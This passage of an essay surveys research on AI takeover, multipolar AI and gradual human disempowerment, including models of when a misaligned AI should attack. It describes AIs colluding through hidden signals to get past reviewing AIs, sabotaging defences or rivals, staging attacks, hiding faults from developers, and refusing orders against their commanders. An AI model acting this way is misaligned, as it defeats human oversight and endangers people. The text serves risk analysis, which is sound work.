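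An AI that refuses illegal orders would restore part of the check that soldiers provide. But it would have to judge which orders are illegal, perhaps in a crisis when lawyers disagree and both sides claim to be the lawful government. The more freely it can refuse orders, the less its commander can rely on being able to correct it when it judges badly. People worried about dictators will want AIs to have more of this independence than people worried about misaligned AI will.

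### Whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards the view that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover, the opposite of what many people assume. He calls his argument a rough research note and is not very confident in it.

He begins by arguing that humans fall far short of their own moral standards, partly because selfishness and cruelty often benefited our ancestors and still sometimes benefit people today. But developers can watch an AI closely during training and reward it for being kind, honest and open-minded. He finds current models nicer and more patient than most people. If the trend continues, a randomly chosen AI will live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human.

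But a ruler who seized power is not a random choice. We know roughly how much humans vary, while the values of future AIs might turn out to be almost anything, so the worst AIs could be much worse than the worst humans. As a made-up example, suppose we score how good everyone's values are, and the average human gets 0 and the average AI gets 1. Scores in each group follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 for humans and 3 for AIs, and anyone who scores below −2 would seize power if they could. That would be about 2 percent of humans, with an average score of about −2.4, and 16 percent of AIs, with an average of about −3.6. The AIs that take over would therefore have worse values than the humans who do, even though the average AI has better values than the average human.

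Davidson then revises this picture, arguing that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom, and less on how good their long-term goals are. If these two traits were unrelated, the AIs that took over would have long-term goals as good, on average, as those of other AIs. He thinks the traits are partly related, so an AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make AIs accept human control, but only moderate evidence that they had also failed to give AIs good values.

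People who seize power for themselves are also more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and some enjoy cruelty or want revenge. Davidson thinks AIs are less likely to have such motives, because developers will try to avoid instilling them. He concedes that bad people often mistreat others to get something, and that a ruler who already has everything may have less reason to do so.

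The biggest weakness in Davidson's case may be that developers are changing how they train AIs. Future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks, such as writing software or doing AI research, where a program scores the result and doesn't reward kindness. This could give them drives such as making steady progress and never doing anything the task doesn't require. An AI with such drives might fill the future with things that are worthless to humans. Davidson mentions this problem but still expects such AIs to keep some concern for people and to create much that humans would value. He suggests training coding AIs in simulated companies, where they deal with colleagues and customers, and developers sometimes reward them for being considerate.

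Davidson's evidence from current models also comes from systems that have never held power, and many people treat others worse once they have it. Any human ruler needs food and breathable air and probably wants some human company, so he has selfish reasons to keep the Earth habitable that an AI may lack. Davidson gives a lot of weight to the argument that an AI able to take over would be competent enough to avoid disastrous mistakes, for example when dealing with threats. But he also says that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well, and the human rulers in question would have taken power with the help of AI. His conclusion therefore depends mainly on what values an AI would have after its developers had failed to make it accept control, which nobody has been able to observe.

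### Whether one takeover would prevent the other

Some people who fear an AI takeover more than a human one might see a coup as the lesser evil. A coup might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race between companies that leads them to cut corners on safety. Suppose that a human takeover would destroy 10 percent of the value of the future and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. If a human takeover ruled out an AI takeover, it would have the smaller expected loss whenever the chance of an AI takeover was otherwise above 10 percent.

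The calculation assumes that a coup would replace AI takeovers as often as it replaced good outcomes, which is doubtful. Someone who stages a coup with AI has to trust the AI with enormous power, and he cannot easily use humans to supervise it because most of them oppose him. This gives a misaligned AI an exceptionally good opportunity to keep the power. If the AI hands the power back, alignment was probably going well, so an AI takeover would have been unlikely even without the coup. Most successful coups would therefore have replaced futures in which nobody took over.

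An AI that hands power back to a dictator might be keeping him as a figurehead until it no longer needs him, like the AI adviser in Kokotajlo's imagined world war. A coup in one country would not necessarily end the race with other countries. A world that had failed to prevent a coup would probably have neglected AI safety too.

The same precautions often help against both dangers. An audit for hidden loyalty to the head of the company may also find a goal that nobody intended, and good security makes it harder for humans or AIs to tamper with a model's weights. Merging all frontier AI work into one national project is an exception. It might reduce the risk from misaligned AI by ending the domestic race, but a would-be dictator would then need to capture only one organisation.

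### How 272 experts rated the risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, losses of more than 100 billion dollars or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

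The experts on average gave power centralisation an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as before. They gave about 17 percent each to misaligned AI and to competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states. The 95 percent confidence interval for power centralisation ran from 12 to 25 percent, so the experts did not clearly consider it more dangerous than the other two. Power centralisation was among the three greatest concerns of 23.5 percent of the experts when they chose from the whole list, which ranked it second behind weapons and cyberattacks.

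None of these figures is the probability of a coup or an AI takeover. The category of power centralisation also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss alone could count as a catastrophe. The scale placed an authoritarian takeover one level below catastrophe, unless authoritarian rule became lasting or democracy collapsed worldwide. The risks also overlap, since a race between states could help a general seize power. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures into a single number.

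The experts may also have been too pessimistic. They specialized in AI risk but were not proven forecasters, and some had volunteered for the study. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, though their question defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues treat their numbers as a summary of expert beliefs, not as measured frequencies.

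The experts also rated multi-agent risks, which include conflict and collusion between AIs and failures that spread from one system to another. These were not among the five risks rated most severe. One expert thought interactions between AIs mostly make other dangers worse and are not much of a danger in themselves. Another was less worried about the first AI to match human abilities than about many later systems working together faster than humans could oversee them. An expert who commented on misalignment expected many narrow systems within five years, each pursuing a goal such as profit or user engagement. This expert therefore expected many smaller harms rather than one all-or-nothing event.

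The experts then estimated the same risks assuming that companies and governments took sensible and affordable precautions. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 7 percent for competitive dynamics and 9 percent for misaligned AI, but stayed at 11 percent for power centralisation. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often also best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical measures alone can do little to reverse this.

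## The view that many AIs can keep one another in check

If one AI or one ruler is dangerous because nobody can stop it, an obvious remedy is to have many powers that can stop one another. For example, an AI that tried to seize a country's electricity grid would have to get past the AIs that defend the grid and those of every company and ministry that depends on it. Those AIs might resist even if they didn't care about humans, because they would lose if the attacker won.

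### If each AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively support this view with a thought experiment in which each new superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values, a stricter condition than doing what its owner wants. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, there is a 10 percent chance that it will be on humanity's side. If a large population of superintelligences survives, about a tenth of them will be advocates for humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans would probably do better in the second case.

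How much better depends on how many advocates humans need. If each of *n* AIs is aligned with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least *k* of them are aligned is

*P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ*, summed from *j = k* to *j = n*,

where *C(n, j)* is the number of ways to choose *j* AIs out of *n*. When *p* is 10 percent, humans have the following chances of being safe:

| Independent AIs | One aligned AI is enough | 5 percent must be aligned | 30 percent must be aligned | All must be aligned |
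|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 65% | 7% | almost 0 |
| 20 | 88% | 88% | 1% | almost 0 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 98% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With 20 AIs, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one is aligned with humans. But if humans are safe only when at least 30 percent of AIs are aligned, their chance of being safe is 7 percent with ten AIs, which is worse than with a single AI, and about one in forty million with a hundred. If 5 percent is enough, their chance with a hundred AIs is 98 percent. As the number of AIs grows, the aligned share settles near 10 percent, so the chance that humans are safe approaches 100 percent if they need a smaller share than that and zero if they need a larger one.

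The right-hand column would apply if any one misaligned AI could release a disease that nobody could stop. The column for a single aligned AI would apply if one honest warning were enough for humans to shut down the other AIs. The real situation is presumably somewhere in between.

The table's figures also hold only if each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. If every developer uses a training method with the same flaw, either all the AIs are aligned or none are, and the chance that humans are safe stays at 10 percent however many AIs there are. In an intermediate case, five companies make twenty AIs each, and each company's AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned. If each company has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. So if 5 percent of the AIs must be aligned, humans have a 41 percent chance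 of being safe, not the 98 percent in the table. The benefit of having many AIs therefore depends on what share of them must be aligned and how independent their chances of alignment are.

### Influence without a majority

Humans may need fewer aligned AIs if they can bargain with the rest. Even if most superintelligences are misaligned, humans might still have some influence, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare to that of small states in a coalition.

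A small group can decide which of two larger ones holds power, as West Germany's Free Democratic Party did. It won about 11 percent of the vote in 1980, but neither of the two big parties could govern without a partner. When it changed sides in 1982, the country got a new chancellor. If two blocs of AIs each had 45 percent of the world's power and humans had the remaining 10 percent, either bloc could win with human help. If one bloc had 60 percent, it would not need that help.

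Humans might have less to offer an AI ally every year, whereas a political party keeps its seats until the next election, whatever the other parties think of it. After the alliance wins, the AI might treat humans as the Spaniards treated Tlaxcala, their ally against the Aztecs.

Coalitions can also form against whoever is in the lead. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, the largest empire tends to grow fastest because more land means more cities and soldiers. People playing against each other therefore gang up on it early, but the game's computer players are bad at this. European states formed seven coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815. They stopped Napoleon, but only after more than twenty years and millions of deaths. If an AI could double its power every month, its rivals would have to unite much faster.

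Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that humans could become a "civilian casualty" of long wars between AIs, even if many of the AIs were aligned. They also accept that if such wars were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble once on a single AI, but they still think humans should on balance prefer many AIs. They use their model of attack and defence times to address whether many AIs would survive in the first place.

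### Whether defenders could hold out

Humans also need fewer AIs on their side if attacks are hard to carry out. Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* gives a reason to think they might be. In the scenario's bad ending, the AI that rules the world infects almost everyone with quietly spreading diseases, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that this AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. If the world's strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors that detect new viruses.

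Buterin's rough guess is that cleaner air would cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant tests by a factor of 3 because infected people would stay at home, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so with these measures each case would lead to fewer than one new case and the outbreak would die out. However, an AI could design a disease to get around some of the measures, and Buterin says that a war with biological weapons would still be extremely dangerous. But an AI already in a comfortable position might not attack if it thought the attack could partly fail.

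Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Attackers and defenders can both use AI to search software for flaws, but defenders can search before releasing it, so he expects them to win in the long run. A voter who faces a superhuman propagandist could have an almost equally clever AI on her own device to point out the tricks. These protections fail if one AI controls every police force, can break into every country's defences at once or persuades people that they don't need any. Buterin therefore thinks that a single dominant AI would make humans less safe, even if its makers meant well, because nobody could resist it if it turned out to be misaligned. He wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, though he also wants to slow the development of superintelligence.

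In the comments, Kokotajlo agreed that one dominant AI is not the only way forward, but he doubted that the second-strongest AI would be on humanity's side. In the scenario, the leading American and Chinese companies have both raced ahead without taking the time to align their systems, and he imagines that by 2028 they have bought up or crushed their competitors. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader. Even then, he expected that aligning an AI would set a company back by more than three months, so the aligned systems would fall behind. Davidson answered that even a six-month delay seemed fine, because building the factories and other physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years.

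Abram Demski, an AI alignment theorist, raised a different problem. In the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, so humans would be asking the attackers to build humanity's defences. If any defence could stop a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. He added that even hundreds of leading companies might not help much, because they would train their AIs with similar methods and data.

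Davidson suggested a test for this kind of sabotage. The company's staff could ask the AI for the fifty most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the AI left out a good idea that the experts had found, this would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the staff could train it to stop. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would agree on what the evidence meant. He compared them to the public, which does not want OpenAI to gain vast unaccountable power but cannot tell whether the company is neglecting a reform out of bad faith or an ordinary difference of opinion. Finnveden replied that pressure from the staff could have a substantial effect if everyone at the company took part. Kokotajlo agreed, but he had been imagining a company where the leaders trust the AI and only a few junior employees are afraid of it.

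### Mistakes that others can correct

Another reason to want many AIs is that a human mistake in one system does less damage if others can make up for it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay by Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which funds research on safer AI, lists the dangers of having only one advanced AI project. An accident or theft there could be a catastrophe for everyone. The project could permanently lock in one group's values, including values that much of the world rejects. It could grow stagnant, as large institutions often do, and ruthless people would fight to run it. Its staff would probably spend less effort on catching a deceptive AI than many independent organisations would together. Rivals with nuclear weapons might strike first if they thought the project was about to take over the world.

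Duettmann finds it odd that so many people consider a single project the safe option when it has so many neglected dangers. She does not claim to have shown that having many powers is safer, and she lists dangers there too, such as that more people could get help with biological weapons and that any of the AIs could attempt a takeover at any time.

She also applies the idea of spreading out risk to software. A system called seL4 gives each part of a program access only to what it needs, so an intruder who breaks into one part cannot easily reach the others. Mathematical proofs show that this isolation holds, and seL4 has helped autonomous machines withstand attacks in a test by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Engineers could confine AIs in the same way, though an AI might still persuade a person to give it more access.

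Developers also benefit from having several chances to build a safe system when nobody knows in advance how to do it. Alignment researchers in 2015 could hardly have described a method for making GPT-4 as reasonably well behaved as it was when OpenAI released it in 2023, because almost nobody had foreseen systems of that kind. Developers found methods that worked fairly well by trying them on earlier, weaker models. If the first AI to match humans takes over the world, its developers have to make it safe without this practice. A flaw in that AI matters less if it cannot take over, because better systems will soon replace it.

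People learn from a mistake only if they survive it and notice it. If a misaligned model behaves well in every test, its developers won't learn from the tests that it is misaligned, and if they use it to train the next model, it may pass on its aims. Trial and error therefore helps most with faults that appear early, such as clumsy lies or open rule-breaking.

### Using AIs that nobody trusts

Humans may not need aligned AIs for every job if they can stop misaligned ones from working together. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed treating advanced AI as a large collection of services. Each does a limited task with limited resources, and together they can do almost anything, including developing new services. He also argued that people can readily prevent collusion between superintelligent systems that only answer questions, and so can use them to work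 on AI safety.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler returns to this argument and asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for the most selfish superintelligence. Much depends on conditions that people can control. Collusion is harder among many parties with different knowledge and jobs, especially if they cannot talk to one another and never expect to meet again. For example, a government could ask one AI to design a vaccine and several others, trained by different companies in different ways, to look for dangers in the design. Each reviewing AI gets a reward for every danger it finds that laboratory tests confirm. None of them knows who designed the vaccine or remembers earlier cases. An AI that kept quiet about a danger would give up its reward to help a designer it could not identify and that could never help it in return.

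Drexler says his argument does not assume any limit on the AIs' intelligence. He is responding to the objection that AIs can keep one another in check only if each is too narrow to be dangerous, in which case all of them together might be too weak to matter.

The arrangement still has weak points. Copies of one model may help each other without expecting anything in return, and an AI designing a vaccine could hide a signal to the other AIs in its description of the vaccine. With only two AIs and few restrictions, as in a debate where each tries to expose the other's errors, collusion might become very likely once both are superintelligent. People can be more confident in an answer when they can check it without trusting anyone. For example, if an AI proposes a proof, a simple program can verify every step, so the AI can waste people's time but cannot get them to accept a false theorem. This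 kind of check isn't possible for questions such as whether a foreign government is bluffing.

Companies also want agents that remember past work, talk to other agents and run for days without supervision, and these abilities make collusion easier. Drexler may well be right that people can use untrusted AIs safely, but they would have to accept some inconvenience.

### Why an AI might attack too early

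Rivals could also make humans safer by pushing a misaligned AI to act before it is strong enough to win. Karnofsky expected misaligned AIs to behave well until they reached that point. But if new AIs with other goals keep appearing, each may compete for control of the world, and a misaligned AI that waits risks losing to one of them.

Suppose an AI has a 1 percent chance of defeating humanity today and would then have to defeat every other AI, each of which is as likely to win as it is. Its overall chance of success at time *t* is

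*S(t) = P(t) / N(t)*,

where *P* is its chance of defeating humanity and *N* is the number of AIs in the contest, including itself. If *P* doubles every year and *N* grows by half, the AI should wait. After about six and a half years it is sure to defeat humanity, there are about 15 contestants, and its overall chance has risen from 1 percent to nearly 7 percent. If *P* grows by half every year and *N* doubles, its overall chance falls by a quarter each year. It then does best to attack at once, though it will fail 99 times out of 100.

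The AIs that improve most slowly would therefore have the most reason to attack early. An old model might be in this position if its developers were about to replace it with a version with slightly different goals. Humans would see repeated failed attacks while AIs were still weak, and could tighten their defences before a stronger AI tried. Other AIs might help humans stop any AI that seemed close to winning, because its victory would end their own plans.

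The calculation assumes that only one AI can win. If AIs can agree to share the world, as Yudkowsky expects, newcomers may still reduce each one's share, but they no longer threaten its survival. Whether such an agreement would last depends partly on the advantage of striking first. Suppose two AIs each have a 50 percent chance of eventual victory if both wait. If only one strikes, its chance rises to 51 percent and the other's falls to 10 percent. If both strike, each has a 20 percent chance. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each AI does better by striking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither strikes than if both do. However, striking an AI that waits raises the attacker's chance by only one percentage point. If the betrayal also lowered the attacker's chance by two points, perhaps because other AIs would stop trusting it, neither would gain by striking first.

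An AI could also gain time by sabotaging its rivals' development, or by provoking another AI into an attack that killed enough people to turn the public against new systems. Humans might see that attack as a lucky warning, unaware that the first AI had planned it.

Humans would also have to act on the warnings. In the discussion of Buterin's reply, Yudkowsky pointed out that even after Covid-19, governments did not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, or invest massively in faster defences. A failed takeover might frighten people more than a pandemic of disputed origin, because they would know what had caused it, but it could also kill many of them.

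### Whether competition teaches AIs to cooperate

Supporters of a world with many AIs sometimes expect competition to improve the AIs' behaviour, because customers would abandon an AI that cheated them, regulators would ban it and other AIs would refuse to deal with it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that competition produces cooperation only under conditions that AI deployment tends to break.

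Reputation may restrain an AI agent less than it restrains a village baker. A baker who sells bad bread soon loses her customers, because they know who she is, tell their neighbours and can buy elsewhere before much harm is done. An AI agent may deal with strangers through intermediaries, and if it gets a bad name, its owner can retrain it or relaunch it through a shell company. It may also harm people who never dealt with it and so can't take their business elsewhere.

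Trivedi and colleagues trace part of the problem to training. Developers usually train an AI as if the world did not react to it, which is what they mean by "solipsistic". In the usual mathematical description, the chance that the world moves from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a* is *P(s′ | s, a)*, which does not depend on the AI's policy *π*, its general way of behaving. Once the AI is in use, people and other AIs learn how it behaves and adapt, so the chance does depend on the policy and becomes *P_π(s′ | s, a)*. The more aggressively an AI exploits a pattern in its training data, the more reason others have to change their behaviour, and the sooner the pattern disappears.

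In one thought experiment, three competing AIs book restaurant tables in San Francisco. Each learns to make extra bookings that it may not use, so that its clients are sure to get seats. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing programs treat the extra bookings as real demand and raise prices. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people cannot get dinner, though every AI has done its job. A balance between such AIs could break down even if none of them seeks power.

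Market experiments provide some evidence that AIs may collude instead of keeping one another in check. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to. In another experiment, language model agents learned to cooperate when groups of them competed. But those agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with partners they could identify and rules that never changed, conditions that are often missing outside the laboratory. The pricing results suggest that competition may not protect customers. They are weaker evidence about whether AIs would resist a takeover, because sellers gain from one another's high prices, whereas most rivals of a would-be ruler stand to lose if it wins.

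Supporters can answer that people should create the missing conditions. They could require every agent to have a lasting identity and a public record, and make owners pay for the harm their agents do. Trivedi and colleagues similarly propose reputation systems, rules for markets in which agents trade, and tests in which an AI faces opponents that adapt to it. They also don't think a single aligned AI would be safer, because if its alignment were subtly wrong, nothing else would be there to check it.

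Duettmann hopes that personal AIs will find partners for their owners, negotiate on their behalf and read one another's code to check that each side will keep its word. This could help many people make agreements that are now too expensive to negotiate or enforce. But unless people can read the code too, AIs could also use it to establish trust and work together against humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

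Any such rules would also have to keep up with the AIs they govern. A company can change its model in days, but laws and customs take months or years to adapt, and by then the AIs may have found a way around them.

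## The view that competition can strip humans of power without a takeover

Humans might lose power even if every AI obeyed its owner and nobody wanted to rule the world. Suppose a supermarket chain lets an AI set prices and order stock, and managers approve its decisions each morning. A rival chain drops the approval so that it can respond to shortages overnight, and the first chain then drops it too. Nobody at either company wanted the managers to lose their say, but a chain that kept the morning approval would lose customers to its rival. If the same thing happened in banks, ministries and armies, humans could end up with little influence over anything, and there would be no seizure of power for them to resist.

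### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, imagines where this could lead in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Someone publishes an algorithm that combines language skills with planning, and technology companies use it to build assistants for managers. The software analyzes a company's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can also direct their staff for them and settle quarrels. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, which pushes others to automate too.

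The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Some supply materials, buildings or electricity, and others have robots that can make almost anything. Critch calls this group of companies the production web, and it can keep going without outside supplies. One of the companies develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous payments.

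At first people get many goods at very low prices. But the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the records that could have shown what the companies were doing. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Critics have no case in court, because they would have to show that consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and the companies have well-defended facilities. The companies no longer have to appease anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until humans die out.

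Critch then varies who does what in the story, and humans die out in every version. In the second version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries loosen their rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries loosen theirs or lose importance. A fast version starts when a company releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency. In the second year, three automated organisations have divided the planet among themselves to avoid fighting over it, and are covering it with factories that build more factories.

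Critch calls this kind of process robust and agent-agnostic, and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and he hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone can lead the way. In the production web, the pressure to produce more is robust in the same way, because a company that slows down loses business to faster companies and total production keeps rising.

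In the restaurant example, someone who wants to keep one of the walkers away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade that person to leave his friends. Similarly, closing one AI company might achieve little if another took its place. Critch thinks developers should give AIs strong preferences against pushing humans aside, but he also wants societies to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He says more work is needed to find out what that level is.

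The versions make it plausible that the order of events hardly matters. But they all assume that caution stays expensive and that nobody changes this for all companies at once, which governments have sometimes done. Airlines compete hard on price, but regulators would soon ground an airline that skipped safety inspections to save money.

### Why economies, states and cultures have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that existing institutions would protect humans once AI could do most human work. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they depended on people. Humans also steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But the dependence on humans may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

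In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for more than a century. Most production therefore relies on people as both workers and customers. A café's customers, for example, can buy coffee mainly because they are paid to work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complicated ones, but AI might do those as well. Human work could start to decline even before AI is good enough to replace it. If students expect AI to do a translator's job in ten years, fewer of them will train as translators, which gives employers another reason to automate translation.

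Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped persuade rulers to pay for schools and extend political rights. They point to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might behave similarly, and AI surveillance could help it stop protests before they started.

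Norway is a partial counterexample. It was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and still is, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in where the government's money comes from. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to run the country, so it doesn't show what would happen if a government didn't need its citizens at all.

Culture has also depended on people because an ideology that ruined everyone who believed in it would tend to disappear with them, which roughly limited how harmful it could be. That limit would no longer hold if AIs wrote, passed on and consumed most of a culture. Kulveit and colleagues see an early sign of this in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the stories became training data for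 later models. A few lines of prompting could then make even other companies' models adopt the character. But the harm was small, and Sydney became famous because humans found it interesting, so it is weak evidence about a culture that could do without a human audience.

### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one part of society influences another, the effect can be harmful as well as helpful. Whichever of the three still served people might correct the others. For example, voters could make the government tax AI companies and share out the money. But an industry can also use its wealth to shape both laws and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

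A remedy can also weaken the part of society that provides it. Suppose AI does nearly all the work, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Nobody would go hungry, but people would rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If it stopped paying people who protest, they could not threaten to strike. Letting the government restrict manipulative AI content would similarly give officials more control over what voters hear. Giving voters more power over the government would make it easier to influence the government by manipulating voters.

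Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than ever, but they control a shrinking share of the world's wealth and make fewer of its decisions. The researchers compare this to many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AIs outbid them for land and energy. This could end in extinction, and the researchers say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

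The move from relative to absolute disempowerment is the weakest step in the argument. A very small share of an enormous economy could feed everyone, so the argument needs a reason why humans would lose even that. Rising prices for land and energy could ruin people who own neither. Owners would be safe only as long as others respected their property, which is uncertain if the owners have no useful work to offer.

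### How competition could select for AIs that neglect humans

Competition might change the AIs as well as the institutions that use them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that evolution can occur without genes, as long as individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others. AIs could easily meet these conditions, since customers adapt them to different purposes, while developers base new models on old ones and imitate whatever sells.

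For example, suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law. The second AI can do everything the first can and occasionally something more profitable, so other companies copy it. Similarly, an AI that has become part of every office routine will outlast one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, but the AI need not intend anything, just as a cuckoo need not understand why it lays its eggs in other birds' nests. In an example from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, an AI helps people build more intelligent AIs that are also harder to understand. Humans lose some control as a result, even though everyone involved may be pleased with the new AIs.

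A simple model gives an idea of how fast this could happen. Suppose that some AIs spend part of their resources on human interests, and that their resources therefore grow more slowly than those of the other AIs, by *s* a year. If *x(t)* is their share of all resources after *t* years, their odds against the rest are

*x(t) / (1 − x(t)) = [x(0) / (1 − x(0))] · e^(−st)*

When their share falls from 90 to 10 percent, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:9, a factor of 81. This takes ln 81 / *s*, or about 4.4 / *s*, years.

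| Growth lost each year (*s*) | From 90% to 50% | From 90% to 10% | From 90% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 110 years | 220 years | 340 years |
| 0.1 | 22 years | 44 years | 68 years |
| 0.5 | 4 years | 9 years | 14 years |

If *s* is 0.02, people have several generations to notice the problem and respond. If *s* is 0.5, the AIs that care about humans go from dominance to a small minority in less than a decade. Hendrycks expects AIs to change much faster than living things because a new generation of AIs might take minutes, which is a reason to worry about the bottom row. Even then, the AIs that care about humans could grow richer while their share of resources shrinks. If their resources grow by 8 percent a year and those of the AIs that neglect humans grow by 10 percent, the AIs that care about humans still double their resources about every nine years.

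Law could make *s* zero or negative. An AI that breaks the law whenever it can get away with it has no advantage if fines cost its owner more, on average, than the crimes bring in. Customers could have the same effect by choosing AIs that treat people well. But Hendrycks notes that an AI can attract customers by only appearing useful, so customers help only to the extent that they can tell whether an AI is as good as it appears.

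Taxes can preserve a share for AIs that care about humans even if *s* stays positive. Suppose a government takes 2 percent of the other AIs' resources every year and gives them to the AIs that spend on humans. If *s* is 0.1, their share settles at 0.02 / 0.1, or 20 percent. If *s* is 0.02 or less, they end up with almost everything. All these remedies require governments to stop companies from moving to countries with looser rules, as companies do in Critch's third version. Hendrycks accepts that worldwide coordination could stop natural selection among AIs, but says this coordination would have to be unprecedented.

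Hendrycks cites the field's history as evidence that competition already makes AI less safe. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Developers later moved to networks that teach themselves because these perform better, even though developers understand them less well. This shows that developers will give up some control for performance, but not that the networks that succeed will be the ones that neglect humans, because developers also choose which models to keep. People turned wolves into dogs by breeding the tamer ones, but they could see which animals bit, whereas an AI might hide its faults.

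### If every company served its shareholders

In the discussion under Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why shareholders fare so badly in the production web. If a company's AIs try to benefit its shareholders, the company can still automate completely, trade with the other automated companies and reinvest its profits. It should grow as fast as any competitor and make its shareholders immensely rich, and Christiano asked where that wealth goes in the story. An AI chief executive that cared about the shareholders would work as hard to get oxygen for them as to get electricity for its factories, and it would warn the board long before oxygen ran short. If it did neither, it would be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and the remedy would be to align each AI with its owner.

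Christiano also thought the cost of looking after humans was too small to matter. He estimated that if everyone else saved 99 percent of their income and he saved 95 percent, his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the loss is smaller, just under a third. A rich economy could keep everyone comfortable for much less than the extra 4 percent of income he spends in this example, so *s* would be close to zero.

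Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can gradually reduce it. The AI chief executive consults the board regularly at first, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to consult them less. It may warn them that it will then make more choices they dislike, and they tell it to go ahead. Each board wishes that all the boards would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Small losses can also add up. If each of a million successive decisions preserved 99.99 percent of what the board wanted, practically nothing of it would be left. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, which the meetings were meant to allow the board to do.

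Critch also worried that simple goals have an advantage in bargaining. The parts of rival societies that care only about production might agree with one another easily, while the societies themselves, which want many complicated things, do not. Christiano asked why American manufacturers would share their methods with Chinese competitors when they could make more money by selling those methods. Critch replied that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained from it. But two companies that served their shareholders could make the same bargain, so the possibility of such a bargain does not explain why companies with simpler goals would win.

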